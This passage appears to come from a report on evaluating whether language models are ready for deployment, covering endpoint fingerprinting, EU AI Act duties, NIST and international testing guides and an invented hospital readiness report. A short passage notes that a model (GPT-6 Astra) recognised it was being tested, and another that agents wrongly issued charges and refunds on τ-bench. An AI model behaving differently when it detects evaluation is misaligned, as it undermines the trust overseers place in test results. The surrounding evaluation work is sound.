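Even an accurate forecast applies only to the model that the developer tested. An insurer that uses a model over the internet sends requests to an endpoint, the address where a provider runs the model. The provider can change the software, hardware, compression or settings behind that address without changing the model's name. Monitoring speed and uptime won't detect this, because the answers can change while the endpoint stays fast and available.

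*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes from outside. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts, repeating each several times, for a total of 800 requests of a few tokens each. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers, as in Laxman's study of medical summaries. The full set of replies is the endpoint's fingerprint.

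Two fingerprints from an unchanged endpoint will still differ a little because of random sampling. The system therefore compares the spread of the replies, using a measure called energy distance. For each prompt, it is

*E* = 2 × avg|*X* − *Y*| − avg|*X* − *X*′| − avg|*Y* − *Y*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are replies from the old fingerprint, *Y* and *Y*′ are replies from the new one, and each average is over pairs of replies. Suppose each reply is a single number. If half the replies in both fingerprints are 0 and half are 1, all three averages are 0.5 and the distance is 0. If every old reply is 0 and every new one is 1, the distance is 2.

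The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and checks whether chance could explain the total. It mixes the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the total. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits that give a total at least as large as the original.

The monitor repeats the comparison every few hours. With six comparisons a day and a 5% threshold, an endpoint that never changed would raise a false alarm about every three days. Leshin and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive fingerprints and declare a change only when the total passes a set limit. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

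They tested the system by changing models they ran themselves. It detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and stronger compression at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. That was about 18 hours with hourly fingerprints, but it would take three days with one every four hours.

They also watched several companies that host the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while nearly every new fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, counted as a change. In December, the monitor flagged a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is good evidence that the alarms can reflect real events, though it is only one case.

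An alarm doesn't show whether the answers have become worse. Constant alarms may mean that a host spreads requests over different machines, so the endpoint's output always varies somewhat and there is no single moment of change. The fingerprint may also miss a fault that affects only long documents or tool use, because it relies on a few hundred short replies. The insurer could use it as a low-cost early warning, and rerun a fixed set of its own letters to find out whether a change matters.

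### How long results stay valid

A characterisation remains valid while the model, its surroundings and its use stay close to what the tester examined. These can change at very different speeds, and none of this evidence supports a fixed expiry date for a characterisation.

Pan and colleagues' rule is to retest the affected parts when there is a new model, prompt or tool. The same rule should apply to a new host. Leshin and colleagues point out that earlier safety checks may no longer apply after a silent change, so an unexplained alarm from an endpoint should at least suspend the results. The readiness report should include the rules for what to retest.

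Changes in use are harder to date. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts only against conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They also found that the rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's system prompt may have caused some of this weekly variation, though the largest shifts tended to come with new models. A precise rate may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model stays the same.

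Rough knowledge of how a model behaves stays accurate for longer than precise knowledge. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old but still gave a fair idea of which ordinary chat failures were common and which were rare. They were much less useful for agents' work, which had changed most since the conversations took place. An insurer with a steady flow of similar letters can probably rely on its test results for longer than a company whose staff keep finding new jobs for an agent. But a flood that brings in thousands of unfamiliar claims could make the insurer's results obsolete in a day, even if the model, prompt and host stay the same.

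## What do laws, official guidance and published model reports cover now?

Deployers depend on developers for much of what they know about a model. The European Union's AI Act will require developers to tell them more, but only for certain uses and mostly from the end of 2027. The Act requires developers to declare a level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not require a stability class, a minimum number of runs or a confidence bound. Public bodies in the United States and elsewhere give more detailed, voluntary advice on testing.

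### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are standalone systems with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them a few weeks beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. One stated reason is the delay in the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that the postponement does not extend to general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The Act's chapter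 on those models has applied since August 2025.

Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption does not define a significant change, so if a supplier puts a new model inside an employer's screening tool in 2028, the two companies will have to work out whether the tool is still exempt.

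The insurer's claims checker would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not checking whether a letter comes with the right documents. The requirements are still useful to the insurer, which can ask a supplier for the same information in a contract.

### What the developer must tell the deployer

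The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes the Act online one article at a time. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, every high-risk system must come with instructions for the deployer. If the insurer's system were high-risk, the main contents might look like this:

| Article 13 requires | Invented example for the insurer |
|---|---|
| The intended purpose | Finding missing documents in English and Spanish claim letters |
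| The level of accuracy, with its metrics, and the levels of robustness and cybersecurity | 80% of decisions right on 1,000 past letters |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may change those levels | Accuracy falls on handwritten attachments |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Results for customers writing in a second language |
| Specifications for the input data, when appropriate | The lowest usable scan quality |
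| Changes to the system that the developer planned in advance | A new model every spring, with its expected accuracy |
| Measures for human oversight | How a clerk can see and overrule a decision |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance | How often the software needs updating |

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figure for what is appropriate.

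In the earlier example, if model A's developer knows that the model fails on handwritten attachments, Article 13 requires the developer to state this in the instructions. Model B fails at random, so its developer may have no such circumstance to report. The developer could declare 80% accuracy and leave out that repeated runs on the same letter often give different answers.

Model B might also satisfy the duty to perform consistently. Over 10,000 letters a month, its accuracy would nearly always fall between 79% and 81%, which is very consistent across the system's lifecycle, even though the decision on any single letter depends partly on chance. A regulator could read "consistently" more strictly and require the same letter to get the same decision, but the article doesn't define the word.

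The Act also uses "robustness" more broadly than most of the studies described earlier. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or from its interaction with people and other systems. A failed database lookup clearly counts, and a customer's unusual wording probably does too. But the article requires developers to declare metrics only for accuracy. A developer could perhaps describe robustness in a sentence with no metric, or could report a ratio of two accuracies, which would miss changes that cancel out.

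### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose and is sufficiently representative. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

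Deployers must monitor the system while they use it. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their industry's governance rules.

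Article 26 doesn't set a failure rate at which use must be suspended, specify what share of outputs a person should review, or require the deployer to test the system before using it. A company could therefore rely entirely on the developer's figures, although tests on its own documents are usually much better evidence of how the system will handle its work.

The duty to tell people about the system is more definite. Deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

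### What the maker of the underlying model must pass on

Many deployers build their own system on another company's model. The insurer, for example, might write its own prompt, connect its own tools and send the letters to a model that OpenAI runs. Under the Act, a company that puts a system into service under its own name is its "provider", the Act's word for a developer. The insurer would then be both developer and deployer. If the system were high-risk, the insurer would have to write the Article 13 instructions itself, using whatever it could learn about the model.

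The European Commission's *Article 53* lets authorities request technical documentation for a general-purpose model, including the testing process and results. It also requires that companies building the model into their own systems receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own legal duties.

*Annex XII* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents for those companies. These include the tasks the model is meant for, its licence, its number of parameters, its maximum input size, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, but no test results.

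The insurer might learn how many parameters its model has but not how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. It could argue that understanding a model's limitations well requires seeing test results, and the general wording of Article 53 gives that argument some support. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how a company can complain if it believes a model's developer has broken these rules.

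Neither documentation duty applies to freely licensed models whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk. An insurer that runs such a model on its own servers may therefore receive no documentation, although it can keep using the same version and test it as often as it likes.

### The standards for accuracy and robustness are missing

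Lawmakers left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A good standard could settle much of what the Act leaves open, such as how many runs a developer needs before declaring a level of accuracy.

The Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard had become harmonised.

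CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Good management may well lead to better testing, but the standard covers the organisation rather than its models' results, so two well-managed companies could still count failures differently.

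The European Commission has requested standards for accuracy and robustness. DIN, the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 on its project pages for accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The quality-management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to publication, so developers can't count on having the accuracy and robustness standards in time.

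The planned accuracy standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. With a standard that broad, each developer may have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists unfinished international standards on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems and on testing AI in general.

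By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead directs their developers to a code of practice, which they can use to demonstrate compliance, though following it creates no legal presumption that they comply. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 15 and 26. The Commission could use those guidelines to explain what consistent performance means before any standard defines it.

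### American guidance treats repeated runs as optional

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: choosing the purpose and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The intended readers include deployers, developers and outside evaluators. NIST took comments until 31 March, and an international guide from July still cites the draft.

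In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers who developed the twelve reliability metrics write that the draft mainly covers measuring what models can do, and treats the number of runs per question chiefly as a choice between cost and precision. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because the pattern of failures is itself a result. A tester who runs each question only once cannot tell model A from model B.

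They also want testers to systematically vary wording, data formats and tool failures, and to ask agents how confident they are, which the draft leaves out. Reports would give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, along with the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Reports would also state whether the results support using the model on its own or with a person checking its work.

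The researchers also make a recommendation about faulty benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and confidently is marked wrong and looks overconfident. When they removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved. They also support the draft's advice to release full records of test runs. Such records showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation on τ-bench, which could not have been seen from a final accuracy score.

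The proposals would improve the guide, but the comment should have been more cautious about the metrics. It describes all four dimensions as independent of capability, although high accuracy alone guarantees a high outcome consistency score. It also offers the researchers' five runs per task as an example without mentioning that so few runs inflate that score. If NIST adopts the metrics, it should require testers to report accuracy and the number of runs beside each score, and to correct for small samples.

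*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a second NIST draft published in August as AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", and the assessment consists of a series of "events", as in athletics. The insurer could use it to plan tests of its whole claims process, including the clerks. But results are hard to compare when each organisation chooses its own events, so the method is more useful for a deployer's internal decision than for choosing between suppliers. NIST's third document is AI 800-3, the statistical guide described earlier.

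### The international guide stops before interpretation

*Best Practice*, the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most practical of these documents. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government bodies. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

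The guide recommends running each question several times, depending on the budget, and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and the full logs. Because the same model may perform differently on another company's servers, the guide also suggests comparing early results with published ones before starting the full test.

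The guide warns that the method of combining runs changes what a test measures. With five runs per task, model B could score from 33% to 99.97% depending on the method, so a report has to name the method used.

Evaluators often improve a prompt before the final test, and the guide recommends using separate questions for this. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the reported result. This stops evaluators from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the final questions, but it can leave very few questions for the final test. If an insurer with 400 letters kept 100 for the final test and found no failures, it could claim a failure rate below 3.0%. With no failures in 400 letters that hadn't been used for tuning, it could claim a rate below 0.75%. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters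 more. To support a claim about rare failures, the insurer should first work out how many letters the final test needs, then tune the prompt on the rest.

Much of the guide concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but may give each model the setup that suits it if they want to measure its best performance. ARC Prize's two harnesses for the puzzle games serve those two purposes. The guide's other principle, that the test should resemble actual use, is more important for a deployer. A score from a carefully tuned setup doesn't show how the model will perform with a prompt written by a busy claims department.

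The network's guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. The insurer could follow every step and obtain a sound measurement, but still have no advice from the guide on whether to deploy the model.

The comparison below uses the same questions for the international guide and the two parts of the AI Act that require companies to give information to other companies.

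| | High-risk systems (Articles 13 and 15) | General-purpose models (Annex XII) | International guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Several per question, number left open |
| Changed conditions | Circumstances known or expected to affect results | Not mentioned | Settings recorded, prompts adjusted to raise performance |
| Intervals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Recommended |
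| Stability | A level of robustness, with no required metric | Not mentioned | No separate measure |
| Limits on use | Intended purpose and foreseeable risks | Intended tasks and acceptable use | What the test covers and excludes |
| Advice to deployers | Oversight, interpretation and maintenance | Technical instructions for integration | Outside its scope |

The Act is stronger than the guide on how to use a system but weaker on how to measure one. Neither would give the insurer the number of letters on which the decision changed, but a tester who followed the guide could count them from the logs.

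### What OpenAI's published reports add

Article 53 doesn't require developers to publish their test results, but large developers publish some of them in system cards and other release documents. For example, OpenAI published a score over five attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that it had checked a simulation against real conversations, though the Act requires neither.

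These publications also have gaps. The five-attempt score was published without the single-attempt accuracy that readers need to interpret it. The simulation in GPT-6 Astra's system card used OpenAI's own coding tasks, which have little in common with claim letters. A misbehaviour rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way if it repeated a task.

Even a good system card describes a model in the setup its developer chose, so the insurer can best use it to decide which failures to look for in its own tests.

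### Who checks the developer's figures?

Under the amended AI Act, independent bodies can apply to assess AI in regulated products and stand-alone systems that use biometric data, such as face recognition. The Act's list of these systems has separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents, so an assessor has to show competence in the relevant technology. For most other stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that set insurance prices, the developer assesses its own compliance.

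Regulators can still investigate. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The Office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. National authorities supervise most other systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, they also keep responsibility for financial institutions. These powers should make false declarations riskier for developers, but investigators are less likely to discover that an honest accuracy figure came from one run, because no rule requires more than one.

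In the United States, NIST runs a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, which developers can't study in advance. This matters because a model that saw the questions in training may answer them correctly on every rerun and still do badly on new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models. NIST warns against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

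Outside evaluators' tests can be unrealistic too, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did. The international guide tells evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it may have affected the results.

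## What should a deployment-readiness report contain?

Deployment-readiness reports have no agreed standard, so their writers have to assemble the contents from several sources. An item belongs in a report if it could change what the deployer does.

In the table, "law" means the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. "Proposal" means a published paper or official guide recommends the item. "Inferred" means the item follows from the evidence on testing, but no source proposes it in this form.

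| Item | Decision it serves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Do the results apply to the system we will run? | Law for the version, proposal for the settings |
| Intended and excluded uses | May we use it for this job? | Law for intended uses, proposal for excluded ones |
| Grid of conditions, with untested cells | What must we test ourselves? | Proposal |
| Accuracy per task and condition, with intervals | Is it good enough for each kind of case? | Law for a level of accuracy, proposal for the rest |
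| Run-to-run stability and stability across conditions | Will similar cases get the same result? | Law for a level of robustness, proposal for the measures |
| Stability class and its rule | Would another tester reach the same label? | Inferred |
| Kinds of failure, with frequency and severity | Which safeguards do we need? | Law for foreseeable risks, proposal for the counts |
| Calibration and refusals | Can the model's own signals pick out doubtful cases? | Proposal for calibration, inferred for refusals |
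| How testers graded the outputs | How far can we trust the figures? | Law for methods and metrics, inferred for the grader's error rate |
| Who tested, and with what interest | Do we need an independent check? | Law for signed test reports, proposal for the interest |
| Expiry date and events that require retesting | When do we stop relying on this? | Law for expected lifetime and planned changes, proposal for the rest |

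Pan and colleagues offer a shorter template, which they call a reliability case. Its headings include the system's intended function, monitoring and limits.

### Which system, and for which job?

A deployer needs to know the model's version, system prompt, temperature, tools and harness to tell whether the results apply. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds filters, caching (reusing stored answers) and routing, which can send a request to a different model, to this list. *Annex IV* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to record the version of the system and of relevant software. That record goes in a technical file for the authorities, so the deployer may have to ask for it.

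Most published results lack these details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to rerun the test could not be found. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave about a sixth of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

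*LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on translation in emergencies, borrows medicine's distinction between on-label and off-label uses. Checking whether a claim letter is complete could be an on-label use of the insurer's model. Judging whether the claim is honest would be off-label, however well the model seems to do it, because nobody tested the model on that task.

The report should also show which conditions were not tested. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a small study of 128 responses, found that six models answered medical questions competently in English, but that this poorly predicted how the smaller ones did in a second language. A developer could honestly document such a model as safe without testing the language or the compressed version that a clinic uses. An empty cell in the grid makes this gap visible. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level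 Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats "not measured" as a useful entry.

### What the figures have to support

For each tested cell, the report should give the accuracy with its interval, both stability figures, and the number of cases and runs. It should print the stability class next to its cut-off and the date the tester chose that cut-off.

The report should base any pass or fail verdict on the confidence bound, as it does the stability class. *READY or Not* (2026) tuned rules for when an agent may act alone, then checked them on new cases. A rule qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability met the target. Of the rules tuned to just reach the target, 46% qualified, compared with 95% of those tuned to exceed it by a margin.

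A report should give both the number of errors and the share that were harmful, because a model that makes fewer errors can have a larger share of harmful ones. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors in 50 conversations and Mistral Large made 114. Reviewers judged 65% of o3's errors harmful, against 32% of Mistral Large's. But o3 made fewer harmful errors overall, 11 against 37, so a reader who saw only the percentages would pick the wrong model.

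The severity of an error also depends on the job. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that a wrong date may be a nuisance in a search index and a legal problem when it sets a filing deadline. The deployer therefore has to help assign the severity levels before anyone sees the results.

*PROOF* (2026) proposes a six-entry reporting card for factual questions. It includes calibration and tests whether a model notices when none of the offered answers is right. The report has to give the model's confidence in the result the deployer acts on. Lonkar notes that a system can be rightly confident about every character in a bank statement and still put a payment in the wrong column. For refusals, the tester should count both the good requests the model refused and the bad ones it accepted.

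### Who graded, and who paid?

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists faults in well-known agent benchmarks. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, broken checks understated performance on the web-browser tasks by 28%. A deployer can't detect this from the score alone, so the tester should describe in the report how the tasks were graded and how often people found the grades wrong.

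The European Commission requires dated and signed test reports in the technical file. A signature identifies the tester but doesn't reveal possible sources of bias, such as who paid for the tests, who chose the tasks and who could stop publication. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings or chance may explain many of these gaps, but a deployer with only one source wouldn't know that a gap existed.

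### When do the results expire?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that age alone doesn't invalidate a result, and that findings about accuracy, rankings, refusals and costs go out of date faster than findings about people and workflows. A date is still useful as a reminder to recheck the results.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, a review date, an optional hard expiry date and the components it depends on. When a component changes, the register shows whether the evidence is still valid, needs a person to confirm it or needs a new test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) also calls for a written record of which events trigger a retest and what the retest should cover. Otherwise, monitoring can reveal a change without anyone knowing how to respond.

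A new model version belongs on every such list, even if it is better on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well two versions of Gemini Flash Lite judge search results. The newer version was more accurate overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older one got right.

A provider may change a model without announcing it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether models favoured business founders from elite universities, and one model's pattern of results changed within a year though its name stayed the same. The paper found no document that required providers to tell auditors about changes. Providers promised notice periods in some cases, but had not kept them in either of the two cases the researchers could check.

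Changes to connected systems can matter as much. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to set its alarms. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients may make the alarms worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

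The European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the 2026 amendments, requires a new formal assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. According to CERRE, whether a new underlying model counts as one may depend on whether the original assessment anticipated it. A deployer should retest either way, because a legally minor update can still change the system's results.

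### An invented report on discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The figures for this hypothetical hospital are invented, but models have been tested on this task. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

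The obvious danger is that a model will leave things out. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for poisoned patients, found that GPT-5.1 omitted an average of 1.45 items per record, compared with 0.68 for doctors. Both invented content at about the same rate.

The hospital runs each of 400 past cases ten times under each of six conditions, which gives 24,000 drafts. Its one-page summary has two parts.

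| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, version of 1 October 2026, prompt 7, temperature 0, with the hospital's record search |
| Intended use | First drafts for adult patients with English records |
| Excluded uses | Children, and any advice on treatment |
| Standard of success | Every listed critical fact present, nothing false |
| Not tested | Spanish records, records of 40,000 to 150,000 tokens, two changes at once |
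| Average accuracy | 95.0%, against a minimum of 94% |
| Stability class | Stable in five conditions, unstable on long records |
| Rule for the class | Stable if the 95% upper bound on disagreement between two runs is below 5%, unstable if the lower bound is above 5% |
| Severe failure | A missing or wrong allergy or medicine, with a limit of 2% of cases in each condition |
| Confidence and refusals | Average stated confidence of 96% on long records, six refusals in all, counted as failures |
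| Grading | Doctors checked every draft against a list of facts, and a second doctor rechecked one in ten |
| Testers | Hospital staff, with free access from the developer |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, host or record system changes |

| Condition | Accuracy (95% interval) | Two runs disagree | Result differs from standard record | Cases with a severe failure | Upper bound |
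|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record, up to 40,000 tokens | 98.0% (97.0–99.0) | 2.0% | – | 0 | 1.2% |
| Reworded instructions | 97.8% (96.7–98.9) | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Notes in another order | 97.6% (96.5–98.7) | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0 | 1.2% |
| Heavily abbreviated notes | 97.0% (95.8–98.2) | 2.9% | 3.2% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Laboratory results unavailable | 97.4% (96.2–98.6) | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0 | 1.2% |
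| Long record, over 150,000 tokens | 82.0% (79.2–84.8) | 14.8% | 17.5% | 27 | 10% |

The accuracy intervals allow for a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case. The hospital counts a case as a severe failure if any of its ten drafts contains one. This is cautious because a patient gets only one draft.

The upper bounds are higher than ordinary 95% bounds because, as Lonkar warns, six separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all six hold at once. The hospital divides the 5% risk of error by six, so each condition needs a 99.2% bound. A condition tested on 400 cases then meets the 2% limit with at most one bad case, whereas ordinary bounds would allow three.

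Of 24,000 drafts, 93 (0.4%) had severe failures, and 90 of those came from long records, where the model tended to omit an allergy recorded early in the stay. A manager who read only the averages would miss this pattern and conclude that the model is ready.

The average also depends on the hospital's choice to test all six conditions equally. If long records made up 5% of real admissions and the other conditions shared the rest equally, the same model's average accuracy would be 96.8%. If they made up 40%, it would be 91.3%, which is below the minimum.

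The conclusion therefore changes from "ready" to "ready for English records of adult patients up to 40,000 tokens, with this version, prompt and tools". The limit is 40,000 because nobody tested lengths between 40,000 and 150,000 tokens, so the hospital doesn't know at what length the problems start.

This restriction works only because software can measure a record's length before the model drafts anything. If the failures had instead affected patients whose allergy appeared in a single old note, staff would have no quick way to set those patients aside, and the right conclusion would be "not ready".

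### Should the report end in one score?

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes software that does produce one. It tests a system, combines up to six measures into a readiness score and can block a release automatically. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

*R* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is a measure, *wᵢ* is its weight, and both sums cover only the measures available for that test. There are three sets of weights, for deployers who care most about cost, risk or speed. The last two columns describe two invented systems.

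| Measure | Cost first | Risk first | Speed first | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the job correctly | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Obeys policy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sticks to the source documents | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Finds the right documents | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low cost | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
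| Fast response | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Changing only the weights changes which system scores higher. D leads with the cost-first weights (0.835 to 0.805), C leads with the risk-first weights (0.840 to 0.815), and they nearly tie with the speed-first weights (0.805 for C and 0.800 for D).

Real rankings can move much further. In *ClawProBench* (2026), changing the scoring rule moved one model 42 places among 60 sets of results.

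There are good reasons to include a single score. A buyer comparing eight suppliers has to rank them, and published weights are easier to argue with than a manager's instinct. Software also needs a definite rule to stop a bad update at night. A combined score can also correct the assumption that a newer model is better. Maiorano found that gpt-5.2 scored 0.710 on a set of finance questions with the speed-first weights, while the older, smaller gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.808. The newer model was slower and stuck less closely to its sources, although its prompt may not have suited it.

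A weighted average lets strengths offset failures, which is why Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of legal research, where skill with numbers can't make up for a citation that nobody can find. With the harness's risk-first weights, a system that broke policy every time and was otherwise perfect would score 0.75. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average with at least two positive weights, one system can beat another overall while being worse on the dimension that matters most.

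Maiorano deals with this through a separate policy rule, which is meant to block any release that breaks it, whatever the release's score. The rule forbids, for example, asking a customer for a password. In one test, removing safety instructions from a prompt raised the share of support tickets sent to the right department from 28% to 35%, but policy compliance fell from 97% to zero. The software rejected the prompt, which someone looking only at the routing figure would have released.

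That failure was easy to catch, and the rule is weaker than it sounds because the software compares a new prompt with the previous version, which itself broke policy on 2 of 60 tickets in one dataset and 4 of 60 in the other. The software also rejected one altered prompt over about one extra violation and two fewer completed tickets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fixed limit on the upper bound of the violation rate would be better. Even then, 60 tickets without a violation would only support a claim that the rate is below 4.9%, which is a weak guarantee when passwords are at stake.

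The blocking software needs testing too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that none of the automatic gates had a statistically significant effect, and that the strongest trend was in the wrong direction. It traced the problem to how the checking software summarised its evidence.

One compromise is to cap the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical measure, as *Willful Disobedience* (2026) does. If the hospital treated every condition as critical, its model would get 82 instead of 95. The lower score is a more useful warning, though a reader still has to open the report to learn that long records are the problem.

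Lonkar sensibly requires a system to pass every critical limit before it competes on a score. System D breaks policy in a tenth of cases, so it would drop out despite its low cost. The report should end with a statement like the hospital's "ready for records up to 40,000 tokens" rather than a score like "95", so that staff know what they may do.

### Cost, gaming and disclosure

The first complaint about such a report will be the time it takes. At five minutes a draft, the hospital's doctors would spend 2,000 hours reading 24,000 drafts. Most of that reading would add little, because rerunning a case gives much less information than testing a new one. Two runs per case would cut the reading to 400 hours and make the accuracy intervals only 17% wider.

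The hospital could keep ten runs per case for patients with dangerous allergies or many medicines. With only two runs, there is a 44% chance of missing an allergy that disappears from a third of a case's drafts. Testers can also retest selectively if they have recorded which results depend on which component, as *R-BED* proposes.

Developers could also game the report by picking easy cases, tuning the prompt on the test, or setting the limits after seeing the results. The readiness score ignores missing measures, so they could also raise it by not measuring something a system does badly on. System C is expensive, for example, and its risk-first score would rise from 0.840 to 0.878 if nobody measured its cost. Maiorano's software lists missing measures next to the score, but people who read only the score would miss them.

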